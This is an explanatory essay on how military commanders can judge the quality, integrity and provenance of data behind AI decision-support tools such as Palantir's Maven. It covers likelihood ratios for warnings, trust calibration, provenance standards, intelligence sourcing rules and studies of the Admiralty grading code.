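# How commanders can judge the data behind military decision-support tools

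## What are military decision-support tools, and how can their data go wrong?

A military decision-support tool is software that analyses data and gives a human decision-maker descriptions, predictions or recommendations, without itself taking the decision. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a simple one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a tool follows a fixed rule and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer tools use machine learning, in which developers show a program many examples and the program adjusts its internal settings until it picks up the statistical patterns in them. These tools can attempt tasks that nobody can write a rule for, such as finding a rocket launcher in a satellite photograph. They therefore depend on data both when they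 learn and each time somebody uses them.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the tools by what they produce. Some describe a situation by collecting and arranging data, some forecast what is likely to happen next, and some recommend a course of action. Many do more than one of these, and errors in a description carry over into any recommendation based on it.

Decision-support tools differ from autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. With a decision-support tool, a person still selects, authorises or vetoes the target. The value of that human control depends on what information the person can see and how much time they have to examine it. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the person may end up merely approving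 the tool's recommendations. They use the word "support" with reservations, because a tool can also weaken the judgement it is meant to help. Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that a US House defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence planning, target development and engagement recommendations.

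### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent American tool is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in pictures from aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.)

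Maven now takes in troop records, logistics data and the state of supply chains, as well as satellite imagery and object detections from drone video, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Officials say about 6 million pages of text pass through it each day, as reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Users see much of this on a digital map, and every US combatant command had the system by March 2026, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

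On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget. His memo set a deadline of the end of September for the transition, though people often date the new status from the memo itself. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make the change. The office in charge, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who runs the Maven programme.

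It is unclear whether "decision-support tool" will remain the right name for Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called it an AI-based decision-support system. A March 2026 Reuters story, carried by The Business Standard as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, calls it a command-and-control platform. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that these are fundamentally different because in one case the system generates targets for people to review, while in the other the military does its targeting directly on the system.

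### From the sensor to the screen

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a walled compound at the edge of a town, and an informant tells an intelligence officer that soldiers sleep there. At this stage, called collection, the data is already limited by its sources. Cloud may obscure part of the photograph, and the informant's reasons for talking may affect what they report.

An analyst then turns the photograph and the tip into a label, "barracks", and attaches coordinates, a date and perhaps a rating of the source. The label goes into an authoritative database, the official store of target records that staff and other tools draw on. An analyst who corrects a mistake on one tool's map may not have corrected the record in the database, so the old label may come back the next time somebody loads that record.

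In fusion, software joins the record to other data about the same place, such as last night's drone video, intercepted calls or a list of nearby units. It decides which items belong together, usually by place and time. A model then processes the result, for example by marking vehicles in the yard, comparing the compound with known military sites or moving it up a list of possible targets. The commander sees a symbol on a map with a short description.

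*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes the last part of this path in a real headquarters. After a satellite pass, one of many computer-vision algorithms searches the image for things like missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections then appear as a live layer in Maven, where the whole staff can see them at the same time. Probasco explains that the software then passes the work from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

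Real paths branch more than this one does. They may include several tools, each using another's output as its input, so an inference from one tool can enter the next as if it were a fact. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly used phone records to score people in Pakistan on how closely they resembled couriers for terrorist groups. These scores then informed drone strikes, although they were probably only one part of identifying a target. Anyone further down the path who received a score without the phone records could not judge what else might explain the person's travel and calls.

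### Training data and operational data

The photograph of the compound is operational data because somebody feeds it to the tool to get an answer about this place. The model that reads the photograph was trained earlier on training data, which for Maven meant a huge set of images that people had marked by hand. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people helped label and curate the data.

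A bad operational record spoils the outputs that draw on it, but an analyst can in principle open the record and correct it. A fault in the training data is carried into the model's settings, where it can affect every output of a certain kind without appearing in any record the commander could call up. Fixing it requires retraining or replacing the model. With Maven, it is also not simple to establish who trained what, since Probasco counted at least 21 private companies that took part in its development with the 18th Airborne Corps, some of which joined or left along the way.

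Soldiers in that corps encountered a problem with training data when the weather changed and an algorithm began to perform worse. The incoming images may have been accurate pictures of bad weather. The soldiers noticed the decline and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm for a wider range of conditions. This depended on users who knew what normal performance looked like and could reach the developers.

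The two kinds of data can also mix. If developers retrain a model on material from operations, the model learns from any images that analysts labeled wrongly.

### Quality, integrity and provenance

"Good" data can mean several things. Data quality is how accurate, complete, current and relevant the data is for the decision at hand. Data has integrity if it has not been altered, lost or corrupted without authority since it was recorded. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who or what changed it, and how it reached the output.

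Suppose an analyst entered the compound as a barracks in 2016 and attached a digital signature, a code that software computes from the record's contents with a secret key. If even one character of the record changes later, the signature check fails. Every system that has copied the record since then has logged the copy. In 2026 the signature is still valid, and the complete log traces the record back to the analyst's name and the original photograph. The soldiers left in 2018, and the building is now a clinic. Although the record's integrity and provenance are perfect, a strike based on it would hit patients.

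Data can also be accurate when its provenance or integrity is poor. A photograph that an unknown person posted online this morning has almost no provenance, but it may show exactly what is at a location today. A clerk who corrects a wrong coordinate without permission improves the record's quality but breaks its integrity.

The quality of data, unlike its integrity, depends on the decision it is used for. A ten-year-old record of a river's course is probably good enough for planning a march, but a ten-year-old record of who lives in a building is close to worthless for deciding whether to bomb it. Nobody can therefore certify a database's contents as high-quality once and for all, though they can certify that the contents have not been altered.

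### Where the faults enter

The compound can go wrong in at least seven ways, at different points along the path.

| Failure | Where it enters | What it could look like at the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at collection | Sensor or human source | Cloud hides half the site, or the informant is guessing |
| Mislabelled | Labelling, for operations or for training | The analyst takes a school dormitory for a barracks |
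| Stale | Storage | The soldiers leave and nobody updates the record |
| Unrepresentative | Training set, or uneven sensor coverage | The model learned from desert bases, and this site stands among trees |
| Duplicated | Storage and fusion | Three reports repeat the same informant, and the tool counts three sources |
| Altered | Any point after recording | A faulty conversion moves the coordinates by 300 metres, or an intruder edits them |
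| Planted | Collection, database or training set | The enemy parks dummy vehicles in the yard |

Staleness differs from the other problems because the data itself doesn't change. The record becomes outdated as the world changes, so inspecting the file for damage will find none. Targeting officials appear to have used outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to Reuters reporting that Hudson cites.

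Duplicate reports can make a tool overstate how likely something is. Suppose an informant is right 70 per cent of the time, and the staff initially think the compound is equally likely to be a barracks or not. One report that it is a barracks raises the probability to 70 per cent. Three such reports would raise it to about 93 per cent if they came from separate informants who were equally reliable and made mistakes independently of one another. If all three reports trace back to one person, the probability is still 70 per cent, but a tool that treats them as independent will show about 93 per cent.

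In war, an opponent may plant false data. The ICRC warns that AI systems are particularly vulnerable where opponents try to deceive them, for instance by tampering with data. Some forms of deception, such as wooden decoy guns, are much older than AI. Machine learning adds poisoning, in which someone plants false or manipulated data where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, perhaps long before the operation in which it does damage.

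Much military data is skewed without anyone intending it. CSET says that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces, and that the data they do get reflects where sensors happened to be available. It adds that combat data is scarce, which leaves models with few examples of the situations that matter most. Language models bring further problems, such as that they can produce wrong information that sounds confident.

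### Who sees what

Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change its display according to a user's role or clearance. This is useful for sharing the system with allies, among other reasons, but people discussing the same target may be looking at different things. Headquarters divide the work differently, but typically the intelligence analyst works closest to the source, with the image itself, older images of the same place and the informant's report. The operator who runs the tool sees detections on a map and can choose which algorithms to apply, so is well placed to notice when a model starts to behave oddly.

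The legal adviser usually works from the target's file. The law requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. The adviser's opinion can only be as reliable as the file's description of what the building is and who is inside. The commander, who has the authority to approve the strike, often sees the most condensed version, which contains a location, a category, a recommendation and other people's assurances.

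Nadibaidze and colleagues quote an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. If that is roughly right, most chances to catch a bad record come before the commander hears of the target. An analyst's doubt about a photograph can help the commander only if it is passed on with the target, and a map symbol leaves little room to record it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

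Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, while trustworthiness is how reliably the tool and its data produce correct outputs under given conditions. A polished display can increase trust without making the tool or its data more reliable, and one embarrassing mistake can ruin trust in a tool that is right nearly all the time.

The goal is therefore calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right, rather than more or less trust overall. Getting the average level of trust right is not enough. Suppose a tool gives 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and an officer who knows only that figure accepts 80 at random and rejects the other 20. On average, the officer will accept 64 right outputs and reject 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct judgements, compared with 80 for accepting everything.

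By being sceptical, the officer has rejected four wrong outputs and sixteen right ones. That might be acceptable in targeting, where a wrong strike can be much worse than a missed one, but it is a very inefficient way to be careful. To do better, the officer needs indicators, which are observable signs such as an old record or a poorly rated source, that are more common among the 20 wrong outputs than among the 80 right ones.

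## What makes a sign of data quality worth a commander's attention?

A useful indicator has to be more common on wrong outputs than on right ones. It also has to be available before the decision, be hard to fake, provide information that the other indicators do not, and suggest an action.

### How far a warning should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how well a sign separates wrong outputs from right ones:

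likelihood ratio = (share of wrong outputs with the sign) ÷ (share of right outputs with the sign)

To use it, a commander takes the odds that an output is wrong before seeing the sign and multiplies them by the ratio.

Suppose a tool labels 1,000 targets and gets 100 wrong, so the odds that any one label is wrong are 1 to 9. A selective warning appears on 60 per cent of wrong labels and 10 per cent of right ones, so it is 6 times as likely to appear on a wrong label as on a right one. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9 that a flagged label is wrong, a probability of 40 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since the warning appears on 60 wrong labels and 90 right ones.

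Now suppose the engineers make the warning more sensitive, so that it appears on 95 per cent of wrong labels and 80 per cent of right ones. The ratio between those two rates is now only about 1.2. A flagged label is wrong about 12 per cent of the time, which is only slightly above the 10 per cent error rate for all labels that the commander already knew.

| Invented warning | Labels flagged | Wrong among flagged | Labels not flagged | Wrong among unflagged |
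|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective (60% of wrong, 10% of right) | 150 | 40% | 850 | 4.7% |
| Frequent (95% of wrong, 80% of right) | 815 | 11.7% | 185 | 2.7% |

The frequent warning is almost useless as an alarm, but the last column shows that the few labels it leaves unflagged are safer to trust than the many that the selective warning leaves unflagged.

A flag from the same warning is also less likely to mark a real error on a better tool. If only 10 labels in 1,000 are wrong, the selective warning will flag 6 of them along with 99 right ones. Staff who investigate will find no error about 94 times in 100, and they may stop investigating. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College essay, cites a related argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people watch a failure-prone system more closely.

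Someone also has to measure these percentages. If analysts re-examine only the flagged labels, they will find the 60 bad ones but miss the other 40, and the warning will seem to catch every bad label. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged labels. War makes this difficult. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that armed forces gather relatively little data from real operations, and that the effects of a decision often appear late and mixed with those of other causes.

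### When a warning should change the decision

Whether a 40 per cent chance of error should stop a strike depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let W be the cost of striking on a wrong label, M the cost of holding back when the label is right, and p the probability that the label is wrong. Striking has the lower expected cost when

p × W < (1 − p) × M, which means p < M ÷ (M + W).

If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a wrong strike is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

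The selective warning affects a commander's decision only if he thinks a wrong strike is between 1.5 and about 20 times as bad as a missed one. A commander who considers the two equally bad would act even on flagged labels, since their 40 per cent error rate is below the threshold. One who considers a wrong strike 99 times as bad would reject even the unflagged labels. For the frequent warning, the range is about 7.6 to 36. A commander who puts the figure at 30 therefore can't use the selective warning, but can use the frequent one to identify 185 labels that are safe enough to act on.

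Nobody has agreed on how to weigh civilian deaths against letting a rocket launcher escape, and the legal duty to take precautions limits what a commander may accept. The formula is still useful for catching inconsistency. A headquarters that applies the same threshold to an isolated gun in a field and a building in a town is treating mistakes about the two as equally serious.

Usually the commander can also wait and check. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how to value a check by how much it improves decisions. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss is $50, so a $20 umbrella is worth buying. A perfect forecast would save that $20 the nine times in ten that heavy rain doesn't come, so it would be worth $18. By the same reasoning, another drone pass is worth some delay if it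 could plausibly change the commander's decision whether to strike, and has no value otherwise.

### Time, fakery, overlap and action

How long it can take to produce an indicator of data quality depends on who needs it. Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues give typical figures for the US military in *Knowledge Elicitation to Prototype the Value of Information*. A brigade receives about 170,000 reports an hour and plans over days, while a platoon receives about 6,000 and plans in minutes or hours. If an analyst needs half a day to establish where a report came from, the answer may still reach the brigade in time, but a platoon needs that information already on the screen.

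Developers, as well as enemies, might fake an indicator. The philosopher Durán (2025) warns in *Beyond transparency* that developers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily by choosing the input data and tuning the model's settings. An accuracy figure is therefore weaker evidence if the supplier picked the test images than if a tester kept them secret from the supplier.

Balis and O'Neill give a good example of a sign that is hard to fake. When the French Army began packing parachutes by machine, the parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with one of them, chosen at random. Balis and O'Neill present this as a way of restoring confidence, but the jump was also evidence that the machine packed parachutes properly, because the supervisor could not prepare one good parachute in advance and had every reason to keep the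 machine in order.

Two warnings with the same cause are worth no more than one. If one label in ten is wrong, and a warning is six times as common among wrong labels as among right ones, a label with that warning is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A second warning of the same strength raises the figure to 80 per cent if the two occur independently among the wrong labels and among the right ones, because together they multiply the odds of an error by 36. But if both appear because of the same old date in the same record, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 40 per cent.

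A warning also has to be one its reader can act on. The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Durán recounts that its error messages were often cryptic and that nobody had adequately trained the operators to respond to them. "Data quality: amber" on a targeting display would be little better. "Last photographed in 2016, new image possible in 40 minutes" would let the commander decide whether to wait for the new image.

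A sign of data quality is also little help to commanders who are unwilling to use it. Balis and O'Neill mention some who asked for new intelligence because the first batch did not fit what they already believed.

### Three published lists

Several bodies have listed what makes a computer's output trustworthy. Three of these lists are relevant to military tools. One applies to a whole system, one to a method of computing, and one to a single report. None gives a likelihood ratio for any item.

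NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers AI systems of every kind. It has seven characteristics:

- validity and reliability
- safety for people, property and the environment
- security against attack, and resilience when something goes wrong
- accountability, which depends on openness about what the system did
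- explanations of how it works and what its outputs mean
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other six characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliability means performing as required for a given time under given conditions. Validating an algorithm on clear summer images therefore does not validate it for snow, however well it scored. NIST wants developers to publish test details with their accuracy figures, and to use test sets that represent the expected conditions. It leaves the thresholds to human judgement.

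The list may change. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The 2023 version remains available during the revision.

The next list comes from a philosophy paper, Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018), which starts from the fact that no human can follow every step of a large computation. If following the steps were the only way to justify a result, nobody would be justified in believing most of what computers produce. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives true results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine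 makes a good next cup more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek named four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is a reliable process. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with the world.

Their next source is robustness, which means that models built in different ways reach the same result. They cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and their contacts, and another that divided the map into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 per cent on the share of people affected. NIST uses the word to mean that one system maintains its performance when circumstances vary. A commander who hears that a tool is "robust" should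 ask which meaning applies. Agreement between two models is weak evidence if developers trained both on the same badly labelled images.

The remaining sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. The history is mainly about techniques, such as which network designs have worked before, and less about one machine's own log. A commander would learn more from the log, such as how often the tool has been wrong about a particular kind of building this month. Durán and Formanek call expert knowledge rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They rank verification and validation higher but admit that they cannot measure how much reliability each source adds.

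In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and explains why a good score is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Durán objects that nothing known about crime supports inferring criminality from a face, so the score gives no reason to believe that any particular person is a criminal. A targeting model could have the same fault. If analysts labelled both the training and test images, a high score shows that the model's outputs match the analysts' labels, including their mistakes.

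Durán adds that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with reported success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. This shows that a record from one place may not carry over to another, although disagreeing with doctors does not prove the software wrong. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine* (2026) treats the boundaries of reliability as a separate dimension from performance.

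The US Army Research Laboratory instead looked at how to value a single report. NATO guidance has analysts grade each report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. But Hanratty and Hammell (2019) point out in *Utilizing Type-2 Fuzzy Sets as an Alternative Approach for Valuing Military Information* that there is no doctrine on how to combine the two grades. The laboratory built a prototype that combines them with the report's timeliness. It calls the result the "value of information", though this is a rating and not the expected gain that Howard calculated.

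The prototype first converts the letter and number into an applicability score from 1 to 9. For example, a report from a fully reliable source with "possibly true" content scores 7. The prototype then combines that score with the report's age, which is "recent", "somewhat recent" or "old", to give a value from 0 to 10. It has a separate table for each of three operational tempos, because an old report is less useful in a fast fight. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets an input belong partly to two neighbouring categories, so scores change gradually near the border between two grades.

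Military analysts, three of them in the pilot session, supplied the rules. They eventually agreed on a set, but Hanratty and Hammell report that their individual answers often spread across three levels, such as 1, 3 and 5. The team deliberately let each analyst decide what "recent" meant. It then judged the prototype by whether its outputs matched what experts expected, and the outputs of both versions did. This tests whether the software imitates the analysts, but it doesn't show how often reports with a score of 7 turned out to be true.

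The score is better suited to deciding what to read first, which is a real problem at 170,000 reports an hour. In a later experiment with soldiers, Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues found that the military context significantly affected how people valued information (*Discerning the Role Context Plays in the Value of Information*). It is reasonable for a measure of usefulness to depend on context, but the mission of the person asking does not change whether soldiers sleep in a particular compound. A report that they do could be extremely valuable and still be false.

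### What a commander can see

A commander looking at a target on a map cannot see most items on these lists, and can at best see a trace of the work that a tester or analyst did earlier.

| Item | Who can establish it | What could reach the commander in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Testers, before deployment | The conditions they tested, to compare with today's |
| Verification | Developers and testers | Whether this is the version they approved |
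| Robustness | Testers, using varied conditions or models | Whether a separately built model or another sensor agrees |
| Record of success and failure | Whoever keeps and checks the log | Recent error rate on similar targets |
| Expert knowledge | Analysts and engineers | An answer from someone who knows the place |
| Security and resilience | Security staff | A failed integrity check |
| Explainability | Developers | The evidence behind this output |
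| Source reliability and content | The analyst who grades the report | The grade and the reason for it |
| Timeliness | Anyone who can see the date | The age of the observation |

Testing gives a commander the starting odds that a label is wrong, such as one in ten, and a sign on a single output should change those odds. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a process's reliability as giving people "defeasible" reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that other evidence can defeat. For example, a tool's strong test record is a good reason to believe its label until the commander learns that the photograph is ten years old.

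Software can sometimes measure a quality that is otherwise hidden. In *Quality of Information Approach to Improving Source Selection in Tactical Networks*, Chan, Marcus and colleagues took accuracy, timeliness, completeness and reliability from military doctrine and looked for network measurements that indicate them, including effective data rate and link integrity. If a display showed that a link had been failing for an hour, a commander could more easily suspect that an empty road on the map was only a gap in the data.

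The age of the data is the easiest sign of quality to show, but it is also easy to get wrong. It should be counted from when somebody last observed the place. If a database resets the date whenever a clerk edits or copies a record, a ten-year-old observation will look new.

### Are sound data and a clear explanation enough?

Balis and O'Neill argue that trust in military AI "cannot be assured solely by resolving issues of data integrity and interpretability". They divide trust into five parts: trust in what people use the AI for, in the data, in the process, in the outputs and in the surrounding organisation. They say these multiply, so if trust in any one is zero, overall trust is zero.

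The barracks that became a clinic is a good test of the objection because its record is outdated but has perfect integrity. Suppose the tool's explanation is also perfect and shows that it recommended the target because a 2016 record lists it as a barracks. The record would still be wrong. An attentive officer might notice the year, but that would help only if the officer had time to look, a way to get a newer image and the authority to stop the strike. Improving the file can't provide any of these. NIST likewise lists systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate as undesirable.

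The objection is right whether "data integrity" has its narrow meaning or a broader one. Even with accurate and current data, a model can misread an image, or a headquarters can use a tool for a job nobody tested it on.

The multiplication is harder to defend. Balis and O'Neill drew on existing literature and interviews, and they offer no scale for measuring trust at any of the five points. If each point scored 0.9 out of 1, multiplying would give an overall score of 0.59, while NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics suggests taking the lowest score, 0.9. A score of zero at one point also doesn't always make the overall result untrustworthy. An operator with no trust in a detection algorithm can still have excellent reason to believe that there is a tank on the road if live video from another source shows it. Being able to check an output can make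 up for a process that nobody understands. Such checks are most feasible for descriptions of things that exist now, and Pfaff argues that indicators of reliability help least with plans and predictions.

The zero rule makes most sense when applied to the organisation. If nobody who sees a warning can delay a strike, the warning cannot prevent a mistake, however high its likelihood ratio. But organisational measures can also raise trust without making a tool better. Balis and O'Neill recommend building trust through familiarity, in exercises and in everyday office software. They also acknowledge that people tend to trust whatever is familiar, and they warn against "trust and forget". One of their remedies is for a tool to monitor its own inputs and alert the operator when they begin to differ from earlier data. Such an alert could arrive in time and point to an action, but whether it deserves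 attention would still depend on how often it appears when the tool is right.

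## How can a commander tell where a piece of information came from?

Suppose the walled compound appears on a commander's screen with the words "barracks, three sources". To judge that label, the commander needs to know who or what the sources are, when each observed the place, and whether any was repeating another. The map symbol shows none of this. That information exists only if people and software recorded it at every step, starting with the first photograph.

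### A record of one target report

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records, *PROV-DM*, in 2013. It describes a history using three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as a photograph, a database entry or a building. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

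The record behind the compound's target report could grow like this:

1. In 2016 a satellite pass (an activity) generates a photograph (an entity), and the record notes the time.
2. An analyst (an agent) labels the place. This activity uses the photograph and generates a database entry, "barracks". The record links the entry to the photograph it derives from and to the analyst, who acted on behalf of an intelligence unit.
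3. In 2021 a clerk converts the coordinates to a new format. This produces a revised entry, which is a new entity derived from the old one.
4. In 2026 an officer interviews an informant and writes a report.
5. Fusion software, which can also be an agent, takes in the revised entry, the informant's report and last night's drone video, and generates the target report.

To check the label, an officer starts from the target report and follows the links back. One branch leads through the clerk's revision to a photograph from 2016. Since the original entry and the revised one are separate entities with their own times, the edit cannot make the observation look newer than it is. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may be two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge."

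Suppose the software opened the drone video, found nothing but cloud and ignored it. The fusion activity used the video, but the target report does not derive from it. W3C illustrates this distinction with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. A display that counts everything the software opened would show three sources for the compound when there are only two. W3C does not specify how to decide whether one thing influenced another, so whoever writes the record has to decide. This is harder when a neural network processes all its inputs together.

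The format also allows a record about a record, so staff can see who or what wrote the history. This matters if a supplier's software reports on its own work. But the format does not ensure that anyone keeps a log. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observe in *Decision Provenance* that people usually can no longer see where data goes once it crosses a boundary between two programs or organisations. A target report may cross several such boundaries before it reaches a commander.

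### Labels and source notes

NATO has standards for attaching information to a file. Its standardisation agreement STANAG 5636 sets out descriptive fields that help people search for data. STANAG 4774 sets the format of confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778 covers how to bind labels and other metadata (data about data) to a file. According to NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), a primary goal is for organisations to bind metadata consistently throughout the information's life, so that partners can trust what they share. The standard covers bindings of various strengths. A weak binding might be a separate file that points to the one it describes, while a strong binding might include a cryptographic signature.

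The confidentiality label controls access. Isode (2023), a paper from a software vendor, explains that a system compares the label with the reader's clearance, using a policy file that can also translate another organisation's labels into local ones. Software can therefore use a "secret" label on the informant's report to determine who may open it, but the commander can't learn from the label who the informant is or whether the report is true. NATO expects security metadata on every data asset but lets the producers of information decide how discoverable each asset should be. A file could comply with the labelling rules and still contain little information about its origin.

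The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets rules for citing sources in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The directive requires numbered endnotes that identify each source's originator, the document and its date. Analysts should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. If five summaries mention the compound and all rely on one interview, the endnote should cite the report of that interview.

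Analysts also have to describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives or possible bias, when this bears on a judgement. They also have to say when information is much older than the document that contains it. For example, an analyst who cites a 2026 intelligence summary's description of a 2016 photograph would have to point out the ten-year gap.

ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a short statement of which sources matter most to the key judgements and which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. This is the part that would help a commander most, because it would show whether three cited sources reflect three separate observations.

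The directive has other gaps for military use. It covers only the types of analysis that agencies have designated, so an entry in a target database may fall outside it. In time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, an agency may send out its analysis first and reissue it with full sourcing up to 30 days later, which may be after a strike has taken place. Agencies usually have to keep records of telephone calls and chat sessions used as sources for only one year. In 2026, somebody could probably find the 2016 analysis of the compound, because agencies retain the finished product, but the notes of a call behind it might be gone.

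Pangea Research reports that the 2024 version of a companion standard for open-source material covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools and handle data that a commercial provider has collected and repackaged. Repackaging can hide a common origin, since two companies may sell the same phone-location data under different names.

### The letter and the number

Readers often see a source's history reduced to a short code, such as "B2". In this NATO system, known as the Admiralty code, the letter stands for the source's reliability and the number for the content's credibility. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War. Analysts are supposed to judge the source and the content separately, because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true.

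Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains on an intelligence course what the grades meant to them. In one task, they read a report that their camp would be attacked, graded with only a letter or only a number, and estimated the probability of the attack. The table gives their average answers.

| Source | Meaning | Average | Content | Meaning | Average |
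|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
| F | Cannot be judged | none | 6 | Cannot be judged | none |

The averages fall in a sensible order, but the captains disagreed widely about each grade. For "fairly reliable", their answers ran from 40 to 80 per cent, a sixfold difference in odds. Samet had already excluded 12 people for incoherent answers, so ordinary users may disagree more.

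The captains agreed much more closely on ranking. When Samet showed them letters and numbers together, the correlation between two captains' rankings of the 25 combinations averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The code is therefore better for deciding which of two reports to believe than for deciding whether either is good enough to act on.

The captains also gave the number for content more weight than the letter for source. In 100 comparisons where one report had the better source grade and the other the better content grade, they chose the report with the better content grade 72 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when they repeated the task two weeks later. Only 10 of the 37 treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual required. The others expected a B source to come with a 2, a C source with a 3, and so on.

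Analysts in the field appear to have graded the same way. Samet cites an Army exercise in which fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87 per cent had a matching pair such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 per cent were B2. A grade given to nearly three-quarters of the graded reports does little to separate good reports from bad ones. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how analysts make judgements, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice because it sounds positive but not overconfident.

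Training may help less than hoped. Samet describes a follow-up in which officers on an intelligence course graded content and differed from the school's answer nearly half the time. A flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions did not help.

Mandel returned to the code with Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), who tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person saw six codes with no report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The analysts thought that E1 (an unreliable source with confirmed content) was more likely to be accurate than A5 (a completely reliable source with improbable content), but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. An analyst may therefore give a commander different answers to "do you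 trust this report?" and "is it true?"

It is less clear whether a conflict between the letter and the number makes analysts inconsistent. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to judge the same codes twice and found that their answers changed more when the grades conflicted, as in A5, than when they matched, as in A1. Kelly and colleagues measured the change with a different formula and did not find this. When they applied their formula to the 2023 data, from 57 people, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for strongly conflicting ones and 0.20 for those in between. But the old formula favours answers near 0 or 100, and the new one mildly penalises them. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

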